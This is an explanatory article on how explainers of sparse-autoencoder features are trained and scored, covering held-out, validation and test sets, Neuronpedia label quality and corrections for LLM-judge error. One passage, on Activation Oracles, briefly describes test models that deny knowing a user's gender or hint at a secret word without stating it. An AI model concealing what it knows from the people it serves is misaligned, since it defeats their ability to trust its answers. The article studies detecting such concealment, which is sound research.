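# Held-out test sets for explainers of neural network features: why the gold set is used once, and how contamination distorts scores

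## What is an explainer, and how is it scored?

A neural network turns text into long lists of numbers, most of which mean nothing to a person reading them one at a time. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the network that respond to a recognisable pattern in the input. One language model can yield millions of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use other language models, called explainers, to describe them. They test an explainer on features whose labels they kept out of its training. The result is valid only if they also avoided using those labels in any decision while building the explainer.

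### One feature, from vector to label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Early work tried to label single neurons, the network's basic units. Most neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recount. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the vector as a few active features out of a large dictionary. With $h$ for the model's vector, it computes

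$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the SAE learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. The list $z$ has one entry per feature and is much longer than $h$, but nearly all of its entries are zero. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features were active at a time. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The second equation rebuilds the original vector by adding up one fixed vector per active feature, each weighted by its activation. The fixed vector for feature $i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and is called the feature's decoder direction.

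In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the passages that most strongly activate feature 14,949, one of about 262,000 in a dictionary for the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models. In every passage, whatever its topic, the token with the strongest activation was *forever*. The feature's existing label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". That label fits *forever*, but a reader with only the label would expect *permanent* to activate the feature too, and the top passages give no evidence that it does.

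### Two kinds of explainer

A prompted explainer reads passages that activate a feature and summarises what they have in common. This approach goes back to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Paulo and colleagues later built an open-source version for SAE features. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens and record where each feature is active. They then give 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, and ask it to describe the pattern.

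The explanation depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. If it sees only the strongest ones, it tends to write a specific description that misses the feature's weaker uses. Excerpts drawn evenly from all levels of activation can instead lead to descriptions too broad to be informative.

A fine-tuned explainer takes the feature's vector as input instead of excerpts. It has learned which words go with which directions through further training on thousands of labelled features. Meng and colleagues give a Gemma model a fixed instruction ending in "The target concept is:". Partway up the network, they add the feature's decoder direction, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the last four prompt tokens' internal vectors, to each of those vectors. They freeze the layers below that point, so that the directions keep their meaning, and train the layers above to produce the feature's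 label token by token. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do much the same with Llama 3.1 8B, but insert the vector at the bottom of the network, as though it were another word of the prompt.

This training is necessary. Without it, the descriptions from Meng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter Gemma model matched the label for only 1.2% of 1,000 test features with strictly filtered labels. The match rate rose to 41.3% after training on 1,500 labelled examples and to 56.1% after 48,000.

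### Where the labels come from

Both teams took their labels from Neuronpedia. Its *Introduction* describes it as an open-source platform for interpretability research and a public database of features, activations and explanations. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of a small GPT-2 model, and for a while it ran an online game in which people wrote the explanations. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players wrote over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. By 2025 the database held more than 50 million explanations, so roughly one in 5,000 came from the game.

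Language models wrote many of the other labels. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, the platform labeled many features by showing their top activations to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asking what the feature was about. One of its label types, *oai_token-act-pair*, uses OpenAI's 2023 method adapted to newer models. A feature can also have more than one label. For a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists "sentences that explain the purpose of a document", by GPT-4o-mini, and a longer label by Claude 3.7 Sonnet about explanatory or instructional text that introduces or guides. The two labels overlap, but an explainer would learn something slightly different from training on each.

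A fine-tuned explainer of this sort mostly learns to predict, from the vector alone, what a prompted explainer wrote after reading the excerpts. This somewhat weakens Meng and colleagues' argument that reading the vector avoids the superficial descriptions that come from reading passages, because their training targets are descriptions of that kind, though filtered for quality. Their explainer can still improve on a label. For feature 14,949 its output was "forever", which fits the passages better than the label does. But they picked this case and a handful of similar ones by hand, so the examples don't show how often the explainer improves on the label.

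### Agreement with a reference label

Researchers can score an explainer by comparing its descriptions of test features with existing descriptions, called reference labels. For each feature, a second language model, the judge, decides whether the two descriptions agree. The judge sees only the descriptions, not the vector or any text on which the feature was active. The score is the average verdict over all the test features.

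What counts as agreement depends on the judge's instructions. Meng and colleagues tell the judge to answer YES if the two descriptions are synonymous, overlap strongly or are directly associated, or if one contains the other, and NO otherwise. Their score is the percentage of YES answers. Li and colleagues use a five-point scale, which they convert to scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. In one worked example from their judge's prompt, a prediction about jazz musicians and concerts gets 4 out of 5, or 0.75, against the reference "references to music". Under the YES-or-NO rule, the same pair should get full marks because jazz is a part of music. "Forever" and "lasting, enduring, eternal states" should also get a YES, for the same reason.

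A score of 56% from one team can't be compared directly with a 76% from the other, because the judges, the features and the filtering of the labels all differ.

### The simulation score

The other main score, which also dates from OpenAI's 2023 project, needs no reference label at all. It tests whether someone who had only the explanation could predict the feature's behaviour. A language model in the role of simulator receives the explanation and a passage of text, and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. For a passage of $n$ tokens with real activations $a_t$ and predicted activations $s_t$, whose averages are $\bar a$ and $\bar s$, it is

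$$r = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact step with the feature, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a feature that responds only to *forever*, on the five tokens of "Nothing lasts forever, sadly":

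| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | Predicted from "forever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lasts | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| forever | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sadly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the broader explanation, the real and predicted activations both average 2. The real activations deviate from that average by −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2, and the predictions by −2, 3, 3, −2 and −2. Multiplying the deviations token by token and adding the products gives 4 − 6 + 24 + 4 + 4 = 30. The squared deviations sum to 80 for the real activations and 30 for the predictions, so the score is 30 / √(80 × 30), or about 0.61. The wrong guess on *lasts* lowered it. The explanation "forever" scores exactly 1, even though its prediction was 8 where the real activation was 10, because correlation ignores overall scale.

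Evaluators repeat this over many passages. Li and colleagues, for instance, average the resulting correlations. If a feature does not activate anywhere in a passage, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero. Paulo and colleagues report that evaluators usually mix the passages that activate the feature most with random ones. This biases the score somewhat but keeps the cost down.

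High scores were rare at first. OpenAI found explanations that scored 0.8 or more for just over 1,000 of GPT-2's neurons, or about one in 300. The scoring method may be part of the difficulty. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) points out that the simulator is itself an opaque language model, and that a high score might reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description. Paulo and colleagues argue that an SAE feature is active in so few contexts (under 0.01%) that telling active contexts from inactive ones matters more than getting the strengths right. They therefore propose tests that take less compute. In one of these, detection, a language model reads the explanation and identifies which passages should activate the feature.

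The judge and the simulator can rank descriptions differently. Li and colleagues ran the reference labels through the simulator, where they scored 43.3 (the correlation times 100), while the best fine-tuned explainer scored 45.6. The gap is small, with a standard error of 0.8 on each figure, but the explainer's descriptions predicted the features' behaviour at least as well as the labels it had learned from. The judge compares descriptions with those labels, so the labels would score 100 by definition, while the explainer scored 76.0 because its descriptions differed from them.

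### What researchers can hold out

Held-out data is data the explainer does not see until the test. The term can refer to different things, but often it means text. Suppose a prompted explainer reads 40 excerpts for feature 14,949 and writes "forever", and a simulator then scores that explanation on other passages. A good score is evidence that this one explanation is true of the feature beyond the excerpts that suggested it. Since a prompted explainer has not learned from any labelled features, the average of such scores over a random sample of features also gives a fair idea of how well it explains the dictionary they came from.

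Testing a fine-tuned explainer on new text isn't enough, because it may have memorized the feature's label. Researchers have to hold out whole features, including both the vector and the label. Li and colleagues held out 1,550 features, 50 from each layer, and Meng and colleagues held out 2,200 from each dictionary they trained on. Success on held-out features supports the claim that the explainer can describe features it wasn't trained on, provided they come from the same dictionary.

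Even that claim needs a baseline, since an unseen feature may be close to one in the training set. Li and colleagues built a lookup method that copies the label of the training feature with the most similar vector. The judge gave it 58.5. An explainer that scored 60 on the same features would have learned very little beyond copying labels from similar features, so the 76.0 is best read as a lead of about 18 points over lookup.

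Showing that an explainer also works on SAEs or models it wasn't trained on requires holding out a whole dictionary or a whole model. Meng and colleagues took the explainer they had trained on the dictionary of 262,000 features and applied it, without further training, to a separate dictionary of about 65,000 features for the same layer of the same model. On strictly filtered features from across the dictionary, agreement was 65.9%, compared with 56.1% on the original dictionary. The test features also differed and may have been easier, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the explainer works better on unfamiliar dictionaries. On another test set, made up of 200 features from the low-numbered end of each dictionary, agreement was lower on the new dictionary (56.5%) than on the original (80.5%).

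To use the same explainer on a smaller Gemma model, they fitted a linear map from that model's vectors to the large model's, using ordinary unlabelled text, and gave the explainer the translated directions. For features of the 1-billion-parameter model, it scored 17.4% on the strictly filtered set, compared with 14.7% for an explainer trained on that model's own labels. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it scored lower than the explainer trained on that model's labels, 32.1% against 39.4%. All of these models belong to the Gemma 3 family and split text into tokens the same way, so the results are evidence only for transfer within that family.

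Li and colleagues gave their explainer raw activation vectors from ordinary text, and differences between pairs of such vectors, instead of dictionary features. These vectors have no reference labels, so the judge can't score the explanations. The simulation score can still be computed, because the activation of any direction on a token is its inner product with the model's vector at that token. The explainer scored 50.6 on the raw vectors and 34.0 on the differences, compared with 38.9 and 18.5 for the lookup method.

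## What are the training, validation and test labels each for?

Machine learning teams usually split their labelled data, in this case labelled features, into three sets. The team fits the explainer's weights on the training set, compares versions of the explainer on the validation set, and measures the chosen version once on the test set.

The training set is unsuitable for comparing versions of an explainer, because a version may have memorized its labels. The validation set avoids that problem, since no version trains on it. But if a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest validation score, that version is probably one of the better ones and probably also scored well partly by luck on those particular features. Its validation score then slightly overestimates how well it will do on the rest of the dictionary. The luck doesn't carry over to features that weren't used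 to choose the version, so the team needs a third set, the test set, for the final measurement.

### Choices that training does not settle

Training adjusts the weights, but people have to choose nearly everything else. They pick a learning rate (how far the weights move at each training step) and a checkpoint (one of the copies of the model saved during training). They write the prompt and decide which layer to insert the feature's vector at and how strongly to scale it. They also choose the decoding rule, which determines how each next token of the description is picked. Meng and colleagues always took the most likely token and cut the description off after 15 tokens. They trained their largest model with a learning rate of 0.000015 and the two smaller ones with 0.00005, and they don't report what comparison, if any, led them to these values.

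Some of these choices can change scores a lot. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers to answer free-form questions about a model's internal vectors. In one test, the explainer has to name the gender that a model consistently assumes its user to be, although the model denies knowing it. A version trained on only one of their three kinds of data got 91% right with its best learning rate and 65% with the second best. On another test, inserting the vectors one layer higher improved the result by 11%. If a team tried several learning rates on the test set and reported only the best result, it couldn't tell how much of its lead was luck.

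The wording of the prompt seems to matter much less. Meng and colleagues tried five wordings, and agreement on 1,000 strictly filtered features ranged from 54.4% to 56.1%, a difference of 17 features that could easily be chance.

The judge's instructions are a choice too, and they can change the score without any change to the explainer. Li and colleagues told their judge to pick 5 whenever it was unsure between 4 and 5, which on their scale is the difference between 0.75 and 1. If a fifth of the features were borderline, this instruction would raise the score by 0.05. A lenient judge is fine, especially if it is equally lenient to the baselines, but a team should settle the wording on validation features before it sees any test verdicts. Otherwise it can keep loosening the rule until its explainer scores well.

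### What counts as "use", and what "once" means

A team uses a test set whenever it learns something about the test features, their labels or a system's performance on them while it can still change the system, the labels or the scoring. Seeing the average score counts, and so does reading individual outputs. If someone notices that the explainer keeps missing features for punctuation and adds punctuation features to the training set, the next score on the same test set will probably overstate how much the explainer has improved in general. Tuning the judge on test items also counts, as does correcting their labels after seeing what the explainer wrote.

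A script that keeps a checkpoint whenever the test score goes up uses the test set at every comparison, even if nobody reads the scores.

"Once" means one round of measurement after all the decisions have been made, and that round can include several systems. A team may score ten frozen explainers together if it wrote down beforehand which results it would publish and which comparison would support the main claim. For example, it might decide that the explainer trained on 48,000 labels is the main result, that the versions trained on less data show the trend, and that the paper will report all ten scores. If the team instead uses the scores to pick a winner, it has turned its test set into a validation set. It can't then present the winning score as a clean test result and must measure the winner on other features.

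If the evaluation program crashes before anyone has seen a score or an output, the team has learned nothing and can run it again. If the team finds a bug after seeing the score, it should fix the bug and tell readers that the new score comes from a second use of the test set.

Reading the test failures after the final measurement spoils the test set for the next explainer if the people building that explainer remember what they read. It can't change the score the team has already recorded.

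### Li and colleagues: 50 features per layer

The 1,550 features that Li and colleagues held out cover 31 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, because Neuronpedia had no features for layer 3.

They held out roughly one feature in 2,600, based on the main text's figure of 131,000 features per layer. An appendix gives 32,000 per layer, or 131,000 in total, but the main text is almost certainly right. They describe each dictionary as 32 times as wide as the model's vectors, which have 4,096 entries, and 32 × 4,096 is 131,072. They also equate 1,024 features per layer with 0.8% of the training features, which works out at 128,000 per layer.

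They don't describe a validation set. They may have set one aside without mentioning it, but a reader of the paper can't tell which features they used to compare settings. A validation set would have cost them very little: another 50 features per layer is less than 0.04% of the dictionary. If they did make some choices on the test features, their 18-point lead over the lookup method is still much too large to be the result of picking a lucky version. Smaller gaps are more fragile. Four of their explainers, all built on closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models, scored between 76.0 and 77.1, and a little selection could easily reorder them. (They treat these four as tied.)

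In one case they did openly pick the best of several results on test features. This was for SelfIE, a comparison method in which an untrained model defines the inserted vector as though it were a word. SelfIE's output depends heavily on how strongly the vector is scaled, so they tried five scales, reported the best explanation and called the score of 40.1 an upper bound. This is harmless because it favours SelfIE over their own method.

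Li and colleagues also returned to the test outputs for three further analyses. To check the judge, they drew 200 test features, each with its label and the explainer's description, and arranged them in 100 pairs. A person who had not seen the examples decided which description in each pair better fitted its own label, or called a tie. The judge's scores gave the same verdict for 64 pairs and the opposite preference for 3. The check was reasonable, but validation features would have served just as well. If agreement had been poor, the natural next step would have been to reword the judge's prompt, which would have meant tuning the measure on the features the team was about to report.

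They also examined 100 test outputs that the judge had scored 0. They attributed only about 27% of these to plain errors by the explainer, and a larger share to faulty reference labels. They concluded that the automatic score may be too low, but they don't report a corrected one. I think they were right not to, because correcting the labels of only the failed features biases the score upward.

As an invented example, suppose the judge marks the explainer's descriptions as matching the reference labels on 700 of 1,000 test features, and 100 of the labels are wrong. On 40 of those 100, the explainer makes the same mistake as the label, which is quite possible if it was trained on labels written the same way. On the other 60 it disagrees with the label, and in 30 of these its description is correct. If a team rechecks only the disagreements, it will find those 30 and raise the score from 70%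 to 73%. If it rechecks every feature, it will also find the 40 shared mistakes, and the score will fall to 69%.

The third analysis concerned the prompt, which normally names the feature's layer. Li and colleagues removed the layer number from 100 test prompts, and 77.3% of the tokens in the explainer's output stayed the same. With a wrong layer number, 75.2% stayed the same. It is fine to use the test set this way to report on a finished explainer. But if the team now drops the layer number from its next explainer's prompt, that choice will rest partly on these test features, so the next explainer should have a fresh test set.

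### SAEVerbalizer: test sets first, training sets last

Meng and colleagues set their test features aside before they made any training set. For each dictionary, they started from the features whose labels had passed a quality filter and then proceeded in this order:

1. They reserved 200 features from the low-numbered end of the dictionary whose labels met a strict "gold" standard. They call this set Low-Index Gold.
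2. They sampled 1,000 features from across the dictionary that met the same strict standard (Global Gold).
3. They sampled another 1,000 from across the dictionary that met the looser standard they required of training labels (Global Train-Standard).
4. They shuffled the remaining features and took the first 48,000 as the largest training set. The first 24,000 and the first 12,000 of the same list formed the smaller ones.

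Some dictionaries had too few good labels for 48,000 training features, so the team stopped at 24,000 or 12,000 for those. The team chose the test sets first, so a shortage of labels shrank only the training set, and every explainer for a given dictionary was tested on the same features. The 48,000 training features include the 12,000, so comparing the two measures the effect of adding labels, without noise from drawing a different sample.

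The low-numbered features have their own set because the designers trained these dictionaries to prioritize those features when rebuilding the model's vector. These features are evidently easier to explain, since the best explainer scored 24 points higher on Low-Index Gold than on Global Gold.

None of the three sets is called a validation set, but the team used Low-Index Gold as one in one experiment, when they trained the linear maps through which the large model's explainer describes features of the two smaller Gemma models. Training ran for 5,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, the team scored the current map on the small model's own Low-Index Gold features, and they kept the map from step 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model and step 4,000 for the 4-billion one. They didn't use either global set to make this choice.

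They then reported the Low-Index Gold scores next to the others. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Test set | Explainer trained on the small model's labels | Large model's explainer with the map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-Index Gold (200 features) | 35.5% | 39.0% | +3.5 |
| Global Train-Standard (1,000) | 17.6% | 18.2% | +0.6 |
| Global Gold (1,000) | 14.7% | 17.4% | +2.7 |

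The largest gain is the least reliable because it amounts to 7 features out of 200, and the team used the 39.0% score to pick this checkpoint from five candidates. The Global Gold result is more reliable and rests on 27 features out of 1,000, so it is better evidence of whether the map helps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the map did worse on all three sets, so the choice of checkpoint can't have produced a false success.

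Meng and colleagues used 200 labelled features from the new model to choose the checkpoint, which qualifies their claim that the map can explain a new model's features without collecting labels for them. Training the map takes only ordinary text. They could have chosen the checkpoint without labels too, because they also tracked how closely the map reproduced the large model's vectors on 20,000 held-out pairs, but they used those figures only as a diagnostic.

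The team also trained and ran the large explainer at six injection strengths and scored each version on all three sets. The strength is the length of the inserted vector relative to the vectors already there, and 0.2 is the default:

| Test set | Strength 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Train-Standard | 18.9% | 50.6% | 52.3% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
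| Low-Index Gold | 44.5% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Global Gold | 16.2% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.4% |

The explainer performs very badly when the injection is very weak, but from 0.1 upwards the strength makes little difference. Meng and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.2. The table isn't evidence that they chose it from these scores, because some setting has to score highest on each set, and 0.2 does so on only one of the three.

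Still, publishing such a table makes further use of the test sets likely. Anyone who now builds a similar explainer and sets the strength to 0.6 because of the first row is using Global Train-Standard to choose that setting. The team scored 22 versions of this explainer on the same three sets, counting the model before any training and the experiments on prompts, insertion points and amounts of training data. Outsiders can score more versions, since the project's public data repository, THU-KEG's *SAEVerbalizer Data*, contains all three sets for the large explainer.

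### Two teams with other kinds of data

The line between training and test features is harder to see in *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) because the training has two stages and only the first needs labels. The team first fine-tunes an explainer on a random sample of features with Neuronpedia labels. The explainer then writes several candidate descriptions for each of a set of features it has not seen. Another language model writes texts to fit each description, and the team runs these texts through the original model to measure how strongly they activate the feature. The description whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the preferred answer, and a clearly weaker one becomes the rejected answer. The team trains the explainer further to favour the preferred answers, then repeats the procedure with the improved explainer.

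The features in the second stage are training features because their activations shaped the explainer's weights, even though nobody looked up their labels. A clean test therefore needs features from outside both samples. He and colleagues state that they evaluated only on unseen features. The main text doesn't give the number of test features, but every score on two of their measures is a multiple of one third of a percentage point, which is consistent with 300 features per layer. The main text also doesn't mention a validation set, although the method adds several new settings, such as how strongly the best description must activate the feature and how far below that the rejected description must fall.

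Karvonen and colleagues held out whole tasks for testing. They trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and predictions of the text before or after a given vector. They tested on seven other classification datasets and on different kinds of tasks, such as naming a secret word that a model hints at but never states.

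For each of their three secret-keeping tasks, they wrote two questions to put to the explainer, chose the better one on a separate set of validation prompts, and reported its result. They kept this choice separate from the final measurement even though there were only two candidates. They also found that giving the explainer the vector of a single token, instead of the whole sequence, could improve the result on the secret-word task, but they used the whole sequence for the main results so that all three tasks would follow the same procedure.

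| Explainer | Data that fits the weights | Data that guides choices | Data behind the reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SAE features from 31 layers, with about 131,000 in each layer's dictionary | None described | 1,550 features, 50 per layer |
| Meng and colleagues | 12,000 to 48,000 features per dictionary | Low-Index Gold, for the checkpoints of the two maps | Low-Index Gold (200), Global Gold (1,000) and Global Train-Standard (1,000) |
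| He and colleagues | A sample of labelled features, then further features without labels | None described in the main text | Unseen features |
| Karvonen and colleagues | About 1 million examples of three kinds | Validation prompts, for the wording of the secret-keeping questions | Held-out tasks and seven held-out classification datasets |

A gap in the third column doesn't mean that a team made its choices on the test set, because some settings come from earlier work. For instance, He and colleagues insert the feature's vector after the second layer because Karvonen and colleagues did, and borrowing that setting used up none of their own test features.

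## What makes a test label "gold", and how far can it be trusted?

A gold label is one that a study treats as the correct answer. In many fields, an expert has checked that label. In research on explainers, language models write most of the labels, and teams differ in how much checking they do before they call a label gold.

Li and colleagues use "gold" for whatever description Neuronpedia holds for a feature. Meng and colleagues reserve it for labels that a language model has compared with the feature's activating text and given the highest score. One of Li and colleagues' test features activates on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its gold label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". Their explainer correctly wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", but the judge gave it 0. Meng and colleagues'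 filter would probably have rejected that gold label.

### How the filter works

For each feature that has a Neuronpedia label, Meng and colleagues collect the stored passages with the strongest activations, remove duplicates and keep up to 12. They cut each passage to at most 18 tokens on either side of its most strongly activating token. They mark that token and, less prominently, any stretch where the activation reaches 60% of the maximum.

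Qwen3-30B, an open language model, then reads the label and the excerpts and makes three judgments:

- **Matches.** For each excerpt, does the label cover the marked token as it is used there (1 or 0)?
- **Consistency.** Do the marked tokens have the same meaning or role across the excerpts (1 to 5)?
- **Specificity.** Does the label give one precise account, as opposed to a vague heading or a list of unrelated things (1 to 5)?

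Labels that pass a first, looser stage go through a stricter one with a new prompt:

| Stage | Excerpts | Minimum for consistency and for specificity | Minimum share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Up to 12 | 3 | 75% |
| Second stage, training standard | Up to 8 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Second stage, gold standard | Up to 8 | 5 | 87.5% |

With a full set of excerpts, a label must match at least 9 of 12 in the first stage and 7 of 8 in the second. If a feature has fewer than eight excerpts for the second stage, all of them must match, because even six out of seven (85.7%) is too low.

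In the team's main experiment, 15 of the 24 explainers agreed less often with the labels in Global Gold than with those in Global Train-Standard, even though the Gold labels are cleaner. Perhaps a very specific label is harder to match, but the team didn't investigate this.

The filter's main weakness is that Qwen sees only the passages where the feature is most active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains what this kind of evidence can miss. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score used five top passages and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never show. Meng and colleagues' filter uses no random passages. Qwen could mark the label down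 for mentioning a year that never appears in the excerpts, but those excerpts can't show whether "2001" activates the neuron.

Huang and colleagues also measured how common such mistakes were. They took 300 of the GPT-2 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each one. The neurons activated on only 64% of the words that should have activated them, and the explanations covered only half of the text that did activate the neurons. These percentages don't carry over to SAE features, because they come from single neurons with labels from 2023, but the problem may well carry over. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who examined SAE features of a Gemma 2 model, report that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the top ones.

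### Most features don't qualify

Before building the filter, Meng and colleagues hand-checked 200 features chosen at random from the layer-31 dictionary of the largest Gemma 3 model. For 155 of them, the top passages had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

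The team doesn't report how many labels passed the automated filter, but the sizes of its training sets allow a rough estimate. For layer 31, after setting aside 2,200 labels for testing, it had enough left for 12,000 training features but not for 24,000. So between about 5% and 10% of the dictionary's 262,000 features must have met the training standard, close to the result of the manual check. For layer 16, which the best explainer describes, the team found at least 50,200 such labels, or 19% of the dictionary, so the 11.5% figure is a poor guide to other layers.

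The best explainer's score of 56.1% on Global Gold applies only to features that would pass the gold filter. Suppose a fifth of a dictionary's features would pass and the explainer is right about 56% of them, which is 11% of the whole dictionary. Nobody has tested the other four fifths, so the explainer could be right about anywhere from 11% to 91% of all features.

The explainer will probably do badly on many features that have no coherent pattern. The most useful answer for such a feature is that it has no pattern, but the team trained the explainer only on features with clear patterns. Its training data included no examples of that answer, so it will write a short, confident phrase instead.

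The filter also removes features that have a clear pattern but a wrong label, as did 22 of the 200 in the manual check. A better explainer would be most useful for these features, but a test based on filtered Neuronpedia labels can't show whether it gets them right. Filtering is still better than scoring an explainer against labels known to be wrong, as long as readers know which features the score covers.

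The filter makes mistakes too. Meng and colleagues looked at 50 of the pairs it kept and found them "generally coherent", but they don't say how many were wrong. Even if all 50 were right, as many as 6% of the labels that passed could plausibly be wrong.

### How bad are the unfiltered labels?

Li and colleagues examined 100 outputs that had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% to vague or wrong reference labels and 11% to the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which had rejected descriptions only slightly different from the label. About 27% were plain explainer errors. The remaining 18% or so involved features that are active on fewer than one token in 100,000, for which there may be too few examples to identify any pattern. Li and colleagues count these as explainer errors too, though excusable ones, which puts the explainer at fault in about 45% of cases.

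Bad labels are over-represented among the zeros because a good explainer will often disagree with a bad label, so the 43.5% figure doesn't apply to the whole test set. The explainer averaged about 76 out of 100, so at most 24% of its outputs can have scored 0. Bad labels can therefore explain zeros on at most about 10% of the test features. The total share of bad labels could be higher, because the team didn't look for cases where the explainer repeated a label's mistake and scored well.

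The best explainer scored 45.6 in simulation and the gold labels scored 43.3, which is further evidence of noise in the labels. A second version, for which Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights instead of a small added set, scored 45.1. An explainer can do better than the labels it learned from if their mistakes are random, because it can't predict those mistakes from a feature's vector and so tends to learn the description that similar features usually get.

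The lead is only about two points, however, and the simulator may work best with descriptions phrased like typical Neuronpedia labels. Li and colleagues had trained it on those labels, and the explainer had learned to write in the same style.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *FADE*. They took 1,000 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 and had a language model write passages to fit each label. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably these passages activated the feature more strongly than random text did. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43, while the team's own labels averaged 0.57. For a dictionary four times as large, the averages were 0.29 and 0.46. The team had used its own measurements to improve the prompts for the new labels, which probably exaggerates the gain. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many Neuronpedia labels could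 be better.

The number of labels that count as bad also depends on the standard. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels from Delphi, an open-source labelling tool, against criteria that included readability and coverage of weaker activations. They rejected 19, but only 2 of those for being factually wrong.

They also asked human experts to write explanations for 27 features. The experts' explanations scored 58% on detection, the test in which a language model picks out the activating passages, while Delphi's scored 85%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were more accurate but had too many qualifications for the model to apply. Their examples make this plausible, but the scores alone don't rule out that the experts' explanations were worse. A team that replaces automated labels with human ones therefore still needs to check the human labels against the feature's behaviour.

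### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even when the label is right, the judge can be wrong about whether an explanation matches it. In Li and colleagues' check, the judge agreed with a person on 64 of 100 pairs of outputs. The paper's main text reports 81.25% agreement because it includes partial credit for near misses. For instance, when the person called a tie, the pair counted as three quarters of an agreement if the judge's two scores were 0.25 apart, and as half if they were 0.5 apart.

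The person only compared outputs and didn't decide whether either one matched its label, so neither figure is an error rate for the judge's scores. A judge that scored everything 0.25 too high could still rank most pairs correctly.

To correct a YES-or-NO score, a team needs two numbers, both measured on single verdicts. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of true matches to which it answers YES. Its specificity $c$ is the share of non-matches to which it answers NO. If the true match rate is $\theta$, the judge will answer YES to a share $s$ of the matches and, wrongly, to a share $1-c$ of everything else. The observed rate $p$ is therefore

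$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this formula for medical studies, where $\theta$ is the share of people with a disease and the judge is an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates $s$ and $c$ from a sample of human-labelled items.

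Meng and colleagues report no such sample for their judge, so any correction of their 56.1% has to rely on assumed error rates. For a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected rate is (0.561 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.361 / 0.75, or 48.1%. A strict judge would move the score the other way:

| Assumed judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
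|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.80 | 48.1% |
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.95 | 68.1% |
| Error rates from another field | 0.871 | 0.968 | 63.1% |

The rates in the last row come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its accuracy may be higher or lower when matching feature descriptions.

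Meng and colleagues' other scores help to narrow the range. A judge with a specificity of 0.80 accepts a fifth of all wrong descriptions, so no explainer should score much below 20%. But the team's explainer for layer 22 of the smallest Gemma model, trained on 12,000 labels, scored only 4.2% on Global Gold, so the judge can't have wrongly accepted more than about 4% of that explainer's bad descriptions. The lenient row therefore looks too pessimistic, unless the judge wrongly accepts a larger share of the best explainer's bad descriptions. It might, because a strong explainer's mistakes are probably closer to the label than a weak explainer's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that reusing one pair of error rates for several systems assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for each.

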